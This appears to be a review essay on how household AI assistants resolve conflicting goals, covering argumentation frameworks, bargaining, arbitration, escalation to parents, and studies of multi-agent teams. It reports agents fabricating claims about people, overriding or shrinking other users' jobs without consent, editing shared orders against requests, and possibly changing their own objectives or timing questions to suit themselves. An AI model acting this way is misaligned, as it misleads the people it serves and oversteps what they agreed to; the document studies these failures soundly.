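- A set **defends** an argument if it contains a counterattack against every attacker of that argument.
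- A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that cannot grow any further without ceasing to be admissible.
- The **grounded extension** starts with the arguments that have no attackers, adds every argument that these defend, and continues until there is nothing more to add.

A preferred extension is a position that somebody could consistently hold. The grounded extension is what even a cautious reasoner should accept. In Maya's case, *a* and *b* each counterattack their only attacker, so {*a*} and {*b*} are both preferred extensions. The grounded extension is empty because both arguments have an attacker. Dung's own example has the same structure. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to think he was a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, which is a reason to think he was not. The framework shows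 that the two sides are deadlocked, but it gives no reason to favour either.

### Bench-Capon's framework: ranking the values

Both assistants could agree that exams and sleep matter, and still disagree about tonight. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* extends Dung's method to cover such disputes. Each argument promotes a value, and the people judging the dispute rank the values. An argument defeats any argument it attacks unless the attacked argument promotes a higher-ranked value.

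Argument *a* serves learning and *b* serves health. If the parents rank health first, *a*'s attack on *b* fails, *b*'s attack on *a* succeeds, and only *b* stands. If they rank learning first, only *a* stands.

The ranking can change from week to week. *From Contexts to Values* (2026) studies frameworks in which an attack can succeed in one context and fail in another. The parents could rank health first in ordinary weeks and learning first just before an exam. An argument that stands in some contexts but not in others is called "context-contingent", and both *a* and *b* are context-contingent under these rankings.

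Like any strict ranking of aims, this one doesn't reflect how much each aim is affected. If health ranks first, an argument about losing a little sleep one night defeats an argument about the most important exam of the year.

### When a fact decides

Now suppose that Maya's parents live apart and that she spent the last two nights at her father's flat. The sensor under her mattress at home recorded an empty bed, and the household assistant read this as two sleepless nights. The education assistant adds a third argument:

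- *c*: The sleep record is wrong, because Maya was at her father's on both nights.

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning: 25 years later*, a retrospective on Dung's paper, distinguishes two ways to attack an argument. A rebuttal supports the opposite conclusion, as *a* does against *b*. An undercutting attack breaks the link between a reason and its conclusion. Argument *c* undercuts *b* because it removes the evidence that Maya is tired, without giving her a reason to stay up late.

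Bench-Capon treats a factual argument as free of values and able to defeat any other argument. Nothing attacks *c*, so it stands. It defeats *b*, the only attacker of *a*, so *a* stands again.

The household assistant might reply with a fact of its own:

- *d*: Maya did not sleep at her father's, because the front-door lock recorded her coming home at eleven on both nights.

If nothing attacks *d*, it defeats *c*, and *b* recovers its evidence.

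| Arguments put forward | What stands if health ranks first | What stands if learning ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *b* | *a* |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *c* | *a*, *c* |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *b*, *d* | *a*, *d* |

In the middle row, the parents' ranking makes no difference, because *c* makes *a* stand under every ranking. Bench-Capon calls such an argument "objectively acceptable". Putting health first protects Maya's sleep against any argument about the importance of exams, but not against a claim that she slept well.

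A false *c* would have the same effect as a true one, because the framework records only which arguments attack which. The education assistant would gain from *c*, and assistants working in teams sometimes fabricate claims. The household assistant should therefore accept *c* only from a source it can check for itself, such as a message from Maya's father. A calendar entry is weaker evidence if the education assistant can write to the calendar.

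Sometimes two sources contradict each other and neither is obviously false. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, give every piece of evidence a credibility score and let the more credible item attack the less credible one. If the door lock is more credible than the calendar, *d* defeats *c*. If the scores are equal, neither item attacks the other, so both can stand despite the contradiction. In Maya's home, it would then make sense to phone her father.

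A fact can also fail to justify an action if the person acting did not know it at the time. Bench-Capon discusses a case in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, takes some from Carla's house without permission. In one version, Carla is a pharmacist. A critic objects that another diabetic may depend on her supply, and Hal's defender replies that she has plenty in stock. The critic answers that Hal could not have known this. Similarly, if the education assistant discovered the faulty sleep record only after keeping Maya online, *c* would be true but would not excuse the decision.

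Even when *a* stands, option A may not be the best plan. The assistants argued about a long session and an early cut-off, and neither mentioned splitting the session. Suppose the household assistant learns that Maya is well rested and raises its score for A from 2 to 5. Both assistants can now accept A, but the product of their gains over the fallback is 8 × 1 = 8, compared with 15 for B. The household assistant's score would have to rise to almost 6 before A won under Nash's rule. The assistants should therefore settle the facts by argument, correct their scores and bargain again.

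### Training models to reach agreement

Dung's and Bench-Capon's methods assume that the arguments are already written down, but language models usually just talk. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model better at such conversations by having it practise against itself.

They wrote no dialogues for the model to copy. Another model generated 1,100 dilemmas, from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to whether to report a friend's affair. It also generated 25 pairs of opposed personas. One persona always wants the cheapest option, for example, while its opposite wants premium resources. Another seeks everyone's consent, and its opposite overrides other people's opinions. Training on a dilemma worked as follows:

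1. The model took one persona, and a frozen copy of the same model took the opposite one. They talked for up to seven rounds.
2. After each round, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether they had agreed on a single concrete plan.
3. If they had, the model wrote the plan up and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5. If they never agreed, the score was 0.
4. The model repeated the dilemma eight times, and training made the wording of the better conversations more likely.

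The training signal for each conversation was its score minus the average score of the eight, divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores varied). A score of 4 therefore counted in a conversation's favour if the others scored 3, and against it if they scored 5. The model learned nothing when all eight scored the same, which happened with about a quarter of the conversations.

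The score measured "Collective Agency", an idea from the team's earlier work. A plan scored well if it increased people's knowledge, power to act, capacity to grow and support for one another, all at once.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues compared the trained model, a version of Qwen3-14B, with the original model and with one trained on Collective Agency by answering open-ended questions without negotiating. Each model responded to 100 new dilemmas with new personas, once by always choosing the most likely next word and once with some randomness. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, judged which of two plans resolved the conflict better. It saw each pair in both orders, and only consistent verdicts counted.

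| Comparison | Wins for the model named first, likeliest wording | Wins for the model named first, some randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiating vs original | 57% | 63% |
| Trained by negotiating vs trained alone | 68% | 73% |
| Trained alone vs original | 40% | 42% |

The 57% figure varied by about ten points between runs, so the 63% figure is better evidence of an improvement over the original. During training, the share of conversations ending in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The model's general abilities stayed about the same.

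Training the model alone, without conversations, on the same measure made it worse at resolving conflicts. Its plans fitted the measure but were often impractical. A model with good values may therefore not be a good negotiator. However, the comparison doesn't prove that negotiating caused the other model's improvement, because the two models also practised on different questions. Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not test whether practising on dilemmas without the conversations would have been enough.

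### Does agreement show a good decision?

GPT-4o-mini was instructed to check that both sides explicitly consented to the same plan, and to reject vague principles and grudging acceptance. These are sensible tests of whether two agents have agreed, but they don't test whether the plan is good. If both of Maya's assistants willingly accepted option A, their agreement would pass, even though A leaves the household assistant worse off than the fallback.

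The quality score was supposed to fill this gap, but the two judges often disagreed about it. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the conversations using the same instructions, it matched GPT-4o-mini's score only 28% of the time, though it matched its own earlier scores 91% of the time. Anantaprayoon and colleagues reply that training needs only the right order, and that plans GPT-4o-mini scored higher also got higher scores from GPT-5.2 on average. But those averages rose only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 to 3.6, for plans that GPT-4o-mini scored 3, 4 and 5. The correlation between the judges' scores was only 0.24, so GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in training, must often have given the higher score to the plan that GPT-5.2, the stronger judge, scored lower.

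One of the published examples also casts doubt on the stronger judge, GPT-5.2. A client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which somebody else is in prison. The negotiation-trained model proposes persuading the client to confess voluntarily, and writes that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". The plan can't ensure that, because the client may refuse. GPT-5.2 still preferred it to the original model's plan, which it criticised for the same fault of overpromising by "ensuring" exoneration.

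The scoring instructions may encourage such promises, because they reward plans in which everyone wins more and contrast these with compromises in which everyone loses a little. But some good decisions are compromises. Maya loses her Saturday morning under Option B, and a model trained this way might present that option as a gain for everybody.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean the two sides compromised too early. They suggest measuring how well the final plan meets both sides' objectives and having people evaluate the results.

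### Persuasive models and checkable records

The therapist example illustrates a general objection to letting language models argue. They write fluently whether or not their reasons are good, so the more articulate assistant may win. Fluent writing may also sway a model brought in as judge. *ARGORA* (2026) notes that most debates between models leave only a conversation, and a judge model or a simple rule then decides the outcome. It is hard to tell afterwards which line of reasoning produced that outcome.

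One reply is formal argumentation, in which the assistants can talk as they like but only arguments in a shared record count. Each entry gives the claim, the value it serves, the argument it attacks and the source of any fact. An ordinary program then works out which arguments stand. Five eloquent paragraphs about the exam still count as one argument, *a*, and repeating them adds nothing. The record can later help explain the decision to Maya.

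*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) examines how much of such a record a program can check. A program can confirm that every entry is complete, that every attack points to an existing argument, and that quoted statements appear in the source text, and it can calculate which arguments stand. A model or a person has to judge whether the record matches what the speakers meant, because no program can establish this with certainty.

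They also tested whether a language model could do the mechanical checks. They inserted errors, such as missing fields and circular support, into 112 small argument graphs that people had annotated. The model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, found nearly all the errors. But it also reported errors in 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on about 6% of them changed when they gave it the same graph again. An exact program avoids both problems and is more than a thousand times faster.

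Neither the program nor the model could catch invalid entries in the field for the type of reasoning, because the record had no fixed list of permitted entries. When a model filled in the field, 24 of the 112 graphs ended up with an invalid entry. Maya's parents could avoid this problem by listing which sources count as evidence, such as the door lock or a message from a parent. They should also decide which value each kind of argument serves. Otherwise the household assistant could label a calm dinner as "health" and defeat every argument about learning.

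A formal record doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Han and colleagues tested several methods on six collections of debates. An earlier method, which has a model generate arguments for and against a claim, was right about 65% of the time, while the model alone was right 74% of the time. Their own method, which builds the arguments from what each speaker said, reached 78%, only 1.4 points above the best result without formal argumentation. Most of these tasks involved predicting who won a debate or whether a reader changed their mind, which depends on persuasion as well as good reasons. But in fact-checking, when Han and colleagues used credibility scores to filter out defeated evidence, the model did better than with the unfiltered evidence in all six tests.

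For a family, the stronger reason to keep a record is that people can check it. Maya's father would probably not read a long exchange between two assistants, but he could read argument *c* and say at once whether she had stayed with him.

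## Referees and appeals to a person

Maya's father can say where she slept, but some disagreements are not about facts. If the assistants still disagree after bargaining and arguing, they could follow a fixed rule or accept an arbitrator's binding decision. A mediator could propose a settlement that they can reject. They could also reconsider the goals behind the dispute or escalate it to a person.

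### Matching the method to the conflict

Janz and colleagues sort the ways of resolving conflicts between agents into ten families. Maya's case has already involved five of them: weighted scores, bargaining, argumentation, voting, and rules that forbid some actions in advance. In arbitration, a coordinator decides, for instance by priority or by making the agents take turns. In a market, agents bid for what they want. Constraint optimisation treats the conflict as a list of weighted requirements and searches for the joint plan that violates them least. Agents can also learn to coordinate from experience, though this gives weak guarantees. Finally, they can rehearse their plans in a simulation.

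The table shows which methods Janz and colleagues recommend for each kind of conflict, with examples from Maya's home.

| Conflict | Suitable methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demands that cannot both be met | Arbitration, refusal and renegotiation, an order of priority | Tablet online until 22:15, all devices off at 21:30 |
| Trade-offs between aims | Weighted scores, bargaining, argumentation | Study against sleep |
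| Competition for something limited | Markets, dividing it up, queues, constraint optimisation | Two children, one tablet |
| Clashes of order | Checks before acting, taking turns, priority, constraint optimisation | Revision and dinner both at 18:00 |
| Side effects | Simulation, joint planning, review afterwards | Friday film nights and missed Saturday sessions |
| Clash with a standing rule | Regulation, argumentation, turning the rule into an objective, priority | A school tablet that locks at 22:00 |

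Janz and colleagues submitted the draft as individuals and based the pairings on their own judgement and on telecoms standards. Some of their reasoning also applies to a home. They think markets suit disputes over resources but not over goals. If Maya's assistants bid for her evening, the result would depend on how much each had to spend, not on how much she needs the sleep.

They also advise against relying on one method. In their default arrangement, rules first remove unacceptable options, then a method suited to the conflict selects from the rest. Simulation beforehand and review afterwards catch what these two steps miss. For a first version, they would use only arbitration, weighted scores, negotiation and rules, which is about as many methods as a family could manage.

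### When a fixed rule is enough

A fixed rule is easy to apply and always gives an answer, but a crude one ignores how much each side would lose if the decision went against it. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) compares such a rule with the judgement of language models. Between two and six simulated robots each had to reach a different goal on a grid, and the aim was for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. The robots exchanged their rankings of the goals once. When several robots selected the same goal, each robot's model named the robot that should have it, without consulting the others. If the models named different robots, the robots waited one step and the models tried again. If they disagreed a second time, a random draw decided which robot got the goal.

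The fixed rule gave the goal to the lowest-numbered robot. Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. The rule gives G to robot 1 and leaves H to robot 2, so the team needs 8 steps. If robot 2 gets G instead, the team needs only 5.

Sinishaw and colleagues ran 500 trials with each of seven small models, which produced 8,511 conflicts. They repeated every trial with the same rankings but used the rule to decide. The best possible average was 13.17 steps.

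| Model | Agreement in the first round | Average steps, fixed rule | Average steps, models decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

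Five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and all seven beat the rule on average. Trials in which the team failed to finish within 100 steps fell from 37 to 9.

This is evidence against a rule that ignores costs, but not against rules in general. The prompts included how good each choice would be for the team, so a short program could have picked the best robot every time, with perfect agreement. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test such a rule. The robots also shared a goal and ran on identical models, and both facts were in their prompts. Maya's assistants come from different companies and have different objectives, so each might well nominate itself.

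A rule is enough when the same conflict recurs, a device can check its condition, and the losing side loses little. If two assistants try to book 18:00 in the calendar, "the first booking stands" is enough, because the other can book 18:30. Even "the household assistant wins ties" would be tolerable for choosing between options B and C, since either is better than the fallback under both assistants' objectives. But it would be a poor way to decide between 90 minutes of revision and none.

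### An arbitration cascade for a smart home

Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, combine rules with a language model's judgement. Ten agents run a simulated home, including agents for safety, health, security, privacy, energy, climate and maintenance. Each has a priority, from 1.0 for safety down to 0.4 for maintenance. When agents send different commands to the same device, the system goes through up to four stages:

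1. **Safety override.** A command from the safety agent wins unconditionally.
2. **Language model.** If the safety agent is not involved, an arbitration agent picks the winner. It uses a language model that sees the commands, the sensor readings, the residents' preferences and the priorities.
3. **Past performance.** If the language model fails, a formula scores each agent's record, and the highest score wins.
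4. **Fixed priority.** As a last resort, the agent with the highest priority wins.

The formula in the third stage is

score = 0.6 × *a* × (1 − 0.5*c*) + 0.4 × *p*,

where *a* is the agent's acceptance rate, *c* is its rate of conflict with other agents and *p* is its priority. Suppose the system has accepted every decision by the energy and climate agents. The energy agent has a priority of 0.6 and a conflict rate of 0.4, so it scores 0.48 + 0.24 = 0.72. The climate agent has a priority of 0.5 but a conflict rate of only 0.1, so it scores 0.57 + 0.20 = 0.77 and wins. In the fourth stage, the energy agent would have won.

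The system accepted 99% to 100% of decisions in the tests, so in practice this score depends almost entirely on conflict and priority. An agent that often clashes with the others loses points even if it is always right. In Maya's home, this could penalise the household assistant for objecting to a string of late sessions.

Residents can change 18 settings in advance, but another nine, including the safety thresholds, are locked. One slider trades comfort against energy. Setting it to full comfort raises the climate agent's priority to 0.6 and lowers the energy agent's to 0.5, which reverses the result of the fourth stage. The devices respond to smoke and gas without waiting for a model's output.

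Rangila and colleagues tested four Gemini models in a home with 16 simulated devices, with and without faults such as a gas leak or an intruder. The safety agent made 27 decisions without faults and 50 with them. In ten further sessions, the system accepted all 3,916 decisions. They also report that arbitration resolved every conflict and always preserved the safety agent's decisions. The design guarantees both results, because the last stage of arbitration always names a winner and the first always favours safety. They don't say how many conflicts occurred, which stage resolved them, or whether the language model chose well, so the tests show only that the system runs.

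The order of the stages is still sensible, because safety doesn't depend on a model's judgement and the home keeps working if the model is unavailable. But the cascade only chooses between commands that agents have already sent. Given a session until 22:15 and a cut-off at 21:30, it would pick one and would not produce option B. It also has no stage for consulting a resident.

### Direct talks, a mediator or a formula

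A mediator can look for a compromise instead of picking a winner. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compared mediation with two alternatives on a simulated power grid. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared diesel generators and batteries. One agent's objective was to cut costs by running the generators and discharging the batteries while grid electricity was expensive. The other's was to save the diesel and charge the batteries to build up reserves.

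In direct talks, the two agents exchanged offers. In mediation, a third agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises. In the third arrangement, an ordinary program acted as an arbitrator. It calculated a weighted average of the proposals after each round, and the last average became the decision if the agents had not agreed after ten rounds.

The program gives more weight to an agent that concedes. An agent's weight is the distance from its opening proposal to the latest average, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that average. Suppose Maya's assistants are settling two issues, tonight's plan and the tutoring budget, each on a scale from 0 (what the household assistant wants) to 10 (what the education assistant wants).

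- The household assistant opens at (0, 0) and the education assistant at (10, 10), so the average is (5, 5).
- The education assistant gives way on tonight and proposes (5, 10). The household assistant gives way on the budget and proposes (0, 5).
- Both have reduced their distance from the average from about 7.1 to 5, so both have a weight of about 1.4. The new average is (2.5, 7.5).

The household assistant now gets most of what it wants tonight, and the education assistant gets most of the tutoring money. With a single issue, the average would stay at 5 as long as the assistants stayed on opposite sides of it. An assistant that moved closer to 5 would get more weight, but its smaller distance would exactly cancel the gain. The formula therefore rewards concessions only when the assistants can trade one issue against another.

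Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method. In the table, 1 is an agent's best possible outcome and 0 its worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Reserves agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct talks | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat the midpoint, and direct talks beat the formula for both agents. Poudel and colleagues conclude that direct talks left little or nothing to gain, but that the results varied a lot between trials and often favoured one side. More structure made the results more consistent and more even, but somewhat less efficient. The finding that mediation was fairer comes from the individual trials, since the agents' averages were further apart with the mediator (0.12) than without (0.07).

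In one set of trials, direct talks took five rounds to reach agreement and mediation took nine. The formula had produced no agreement after ten rounds, because the reserves agent would not let the batteries discharge, so the last average became the decision.

The study covers one hour of one simulated day, so the exact scores would not carry over to a home, but the trade-off between efficiency and consistency might. Maya's assistants will have similar disputes every week, and she may reasonably object if identical disputes are settled differently from one Thursday to the next. That would be a reason to accept a slightly less efficient but more consistent method.

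### Changing the goals

Sometimes no acceptable deal exists for a mediator to find. Suppose Maya is away on Saturday and dinner can't move, which rules out options B and C. The household assistant rejects A and the education assistant rejects D, so only the fallback remains.

*Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues, 1999), a University of Massachusetts report, describes three levels of conflict. The first is within a single agent, when a new promise may clash with its existing plans. The second is between agents, whose plans may clash with each other. If the agents can't find an acceptable solution at either level, they can move to a third, the "meta-level", and negotiate about their goals or how they score outcomes.

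Changing a goal, or how it is measured, goes further than relaxing a requirement, such as accepting 80 minutes of revision instead of 90. The education assistant could replace "90 minutes of study" with "practise the two kinds of question Maya got wrong last week". If that takes 40 minutes, she can start at 20:45 and finish before the cut-off. The assistant could also keep its goal of preparing her for the exam but score sessions by topics covered instead of minutes. Either change may make a plan that looked hopeless suit both assistants, but they still have to return to ordinary planning to check that it fits the rest of the evening.

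Wagner and colleagues tested none of this, and they write that their paper provides few answers. They leave open, for example, who should approve a change of goals. In a home, the objectives come from the parents. If the education assistant could change its own objectives, it might end every dispute by quietly giving up on the hard topics. It should be able to propose a new goal, but a parent should approve it.

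### When to call a person

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule for escalation. An agent should ask a person if its chance of success is below a set threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what it may spend on its own. Under this rule, the education assistant would ask before paying for a non-refundable tutoring course.

But the conflict over Maya's evening could fail to trigger the rule, because changing the cut-off costs nothing and is easy to reverse, and each assistant may be confident that its own plan will work. Assistants that share a home therefore need triggers based on the conflict itself. They could escalate if they have no deal after a set number of rounds, or if a small error in the scores would change the result. Janz and colleagues also recommend human review whenever the outcome has significant consequences.

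An assistant should check whether it can find the answer itself before asking a person. Anthropic distinguishes gaps an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. The education assistant can look up Maya's Saturday attendance, but not how much her parents would mind an early dinner, unless they have written this down.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which ten language models asked for clarification too rarely, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. Other tests found that agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. More recent evidence from software work looks better. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which Claude Code, on complex tasks, stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted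 it, though this doesn't show whether it asked the right questions. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming.

### Several assistants, one busy parent

If Maya's mother has four assistants, each may ask her a reasonable number of questions, but the total may still be too many. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that share access to one person who is only sometimes available. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

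Searching soon stops being worthwhile. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the family's messages contain the answer, and a search finds it 80% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the answer is probably not in the messages, and a second search has only about a 6% chance of succeeding.

An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because the person can answer while it works. It can also keep searching and withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that the best order for answering the questions depends on everything that is waiting, so the agents can't work it out separately. A family would do better with one shared list of questions than with separate notifications from each agent.

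Wang and colleagues designed a policy for coordinating the questions and tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. It reduced the total penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18% compared with always asking, and by 29% compared with searching once and then asking. In a second test, where language-model agents chose suppliers for a business, the policy reduced the penalty by 27% compared with always asking when the person was available a quarter of the time and searches carried a low penalty. It made no improvement when the person was always available and searches carried a high penalty. The simulated person always gave the right answer and the agents never acted on a guess, neither of which can be relied on in a real home.

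### Who to ask, and what to do without an answer

If a family has divided authority by subject, an assistant should take each decision to the person in charge of that subject. In an office, a dispute over spending should go to the manager responsible for the budget, even if a colleague would reply sooner. Questions of fact should go to whoever knows the answer, whether or not that person has any authority.

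The people may disagree as well. *PEMAND* (Sun, Sameen and colleagues, 2026) simulates family discussions with one agent for each member. If the agents still disagree after a set number of rounds, the system takes the median of their answers to numerical questions and a majority vote on yes-or-no questions. Sun and colleagues built it to predict decisions, such as whether a household will move, not to make them. If a family used the same rules to make decisions, the median could work for setting a bedtime, but a majority vote would let two children overrule a single parent.

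Sometimes the person asked to settle a conflict doesn't answer. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) includes a customer service policy in which an agent stops after two failed attempts to get an answer and transfers the case to a human colleague with a one-sentence summary. In Maya's home, the assistants could try her other parent.

If he doesn't reply either, they need a default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that an agent can pause a long task until approval arrives. That works for booking a holiday, but at 21:25 on a Thursday a pause means the router cuts Maya off mid-session. The parents should choose a default that keeps as many options open as possible. They could say that, without an answer, Maya does 45 minutes tonight, finishing at 21:30, and the Saturday session stays provisional until she agrees to it.

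A default also affects when the assistants should ask. Option C needs an early dinner, so it is no longer possible if they ask after dinner. An assistant might delay its question if the default suits its objective. The parents can prevent this by setting a deadline for questions, such as 17:00.

### How questions wear people out

Asking the parents about everything would not keep them in control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic thinks approval can become a habit. According to Hyrax, a company blog, human reviewers in Anthropic's tests stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while an automatic check stopped 937. The reviewers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published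 its data to explain why it was making automatic checks the default, but any system that relies on people clicking "approve" could see a similar decline.

Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, according to Hyrax. They may read a plan more carefully than the twentieth small request. Maya's parents would probably pay more attention to one message with B and C side by side than to separate questions about dinner, the router and Saturday.

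Even a good question can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement stated in the task.

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent an average of 55 seconds reading the assistant's answer, compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. Some of their extra confidence was justified, because the answers reflected their preferences. But they accepted flawed answers more often when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it concerned something else (43%).

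Suppose the household assistant asks Maya's mother whether she prefers to eat at six or seven. She says seven, and the assistant sends a plan with dinner at seven and a study session that ends at 21:50. She may notice that the dinner time is right and approve the plan without checking when the session ends. If 21:30 is a hard limit, the router should enforce it even if she approves the plan.

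## Carrying out an agreement

Suppose Maya's mother has approved option B. The education assistant still has a 90-minute practice paper ready for tonight, Saturday morning is still open in the calendar, and film night is still on Friday, which would leave Maya too tired to revise the next day. To carry out B, the assistants have to schedule a 45-minute session tonight from 20:45 to 21:30 and another on Saturday from 10:00 to 10:45, and move film night from Friday to Saturday evening.

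Carrying out an agreement can go wrong in ordinary ways. The household assistant may book a dentist appointment for Saturday at ten before it reads the message about the session. The education assistant may report that it has swapped the practice paper when it hasn't. Or the household assistant may move film night before Maya has answered the education assistant, and if she then says no, the family has given up its Friday for nothing.

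### One agent for everybody, or one each

Paliskara and colleagues measured how much a group loses when each person has a separate agent. In each of 77 scenarios across four simulated environments, they compared a coordinator that serves every user with a team in which each agent serves one user. Agents could message each other in "talking" teams but not in silent ones. They tested two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, though not every model ran in every environment.

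- **Shared budget (25 scenarios).** Between 4 and 16 researchers leave jobs to run overnight on one budget of AI tokens, the units in which providers meter the use of a model. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. The researchers mention deadlines and consequences but never give a job a numerical value. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible plan.
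- **Merge queue (3 scenarios).** Four users each want a fix included in a software release, but the one or two machines that test the code can't get through all four before the deadline. The scoring is similar.
- **Clinic (24 scenarios).** Urgent patients phone a clinic that has no free appointments. An agent must move a routine appointment to make room, then find that patient a new time. The case counts as a success only if the agents do both. In half the scenarios each patient gives all the facts in one call, and in the other half the facts are scattered over two to five calls.
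- **Group orders (25 scenarios).** Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one person makes a request that affects the others. Darius, for example, has coeliac disease and asks the group not to spend its budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain side dishes will do. The score is the share of runs in which the final order respects the request.

The table gives the results for the two Claude models, in per cent.

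| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, talking team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, talking team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, facts in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinic, scattered facts | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Group orders | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

The coordinator did better than the teams in every row. It also met the request in group orders about twice as often as the teams did across all four models tested there. In the clinic, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams succeeded with 93% of patients who told one agent everything, close to the coordinator's 97%. When the facts were scattered among agents, the teams' success rate fell to 57%, compared with 93% for the coordinator.

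Silent teams did badly in the shared budget, reaching 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. They also rarely met the request in group orders. But in the clinic they matched or beat the talking teams for every model except GPT-5.6 Terra. With Opus 5, on the runs that both completed, silent teams succeeded with 81% of patients and talking teams with 69.5%. The clinic's agents could all read the same calendar and patient notes, so they could coordinate without sending messages. This suggests that an accurate shared calendar may help Maya's family more than a chat channel between the assistants.

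### Where the teams went wrong

When agents shared a budget, many did nothing. In groups of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once. In groups of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. Nobody was responsible for deciding which jobs mattered most, and the agents spent much of the budget on jobs that were never finished.

Other agents overstepped by stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so a high group score is a poor test of whether agents keep their agreements. If the household assistant deleted Maya's Saturday session because the dentist mattered more, it might be right, but the education assistant would have no reason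 to accept option B next time.

The main problem in group orders was timing. The system delivers a message only when the receiving agent finishes what it is doing, so an agent can place the order while a message is waiting. In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but the request had reached that agent before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of those runs. The agent respected the request 56% to 68% of the time when it had received the message, compared with 19% to 36% when the message was still waiting. Receiving the message was clearly associated with better results, but agents also ignored many requests that they could see.

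Agents also edited the order against the request, removing an item the person wanted or adding one they had declined. This happened at least once in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. In more than half of the Claude runs, an agent stated something about a person that it had no evidence for, as if the education assistant told the household assistant that Maya likes early starts when nobody had said so. Paliskara and colleagues do not show that the edits or the fabricated claims caused the teams' poorer results.

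In the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed a patient with scattered facts, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. Opus 5's agents mostly booked these patients for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a place on the waiting list, advice on self-care or a referral to the emergency department.

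### Which remedies worked

For the shared budget, the researchers added a lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that directs the others. Teams with any version of the lead did better than the team without one. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value per token did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of sixteen.

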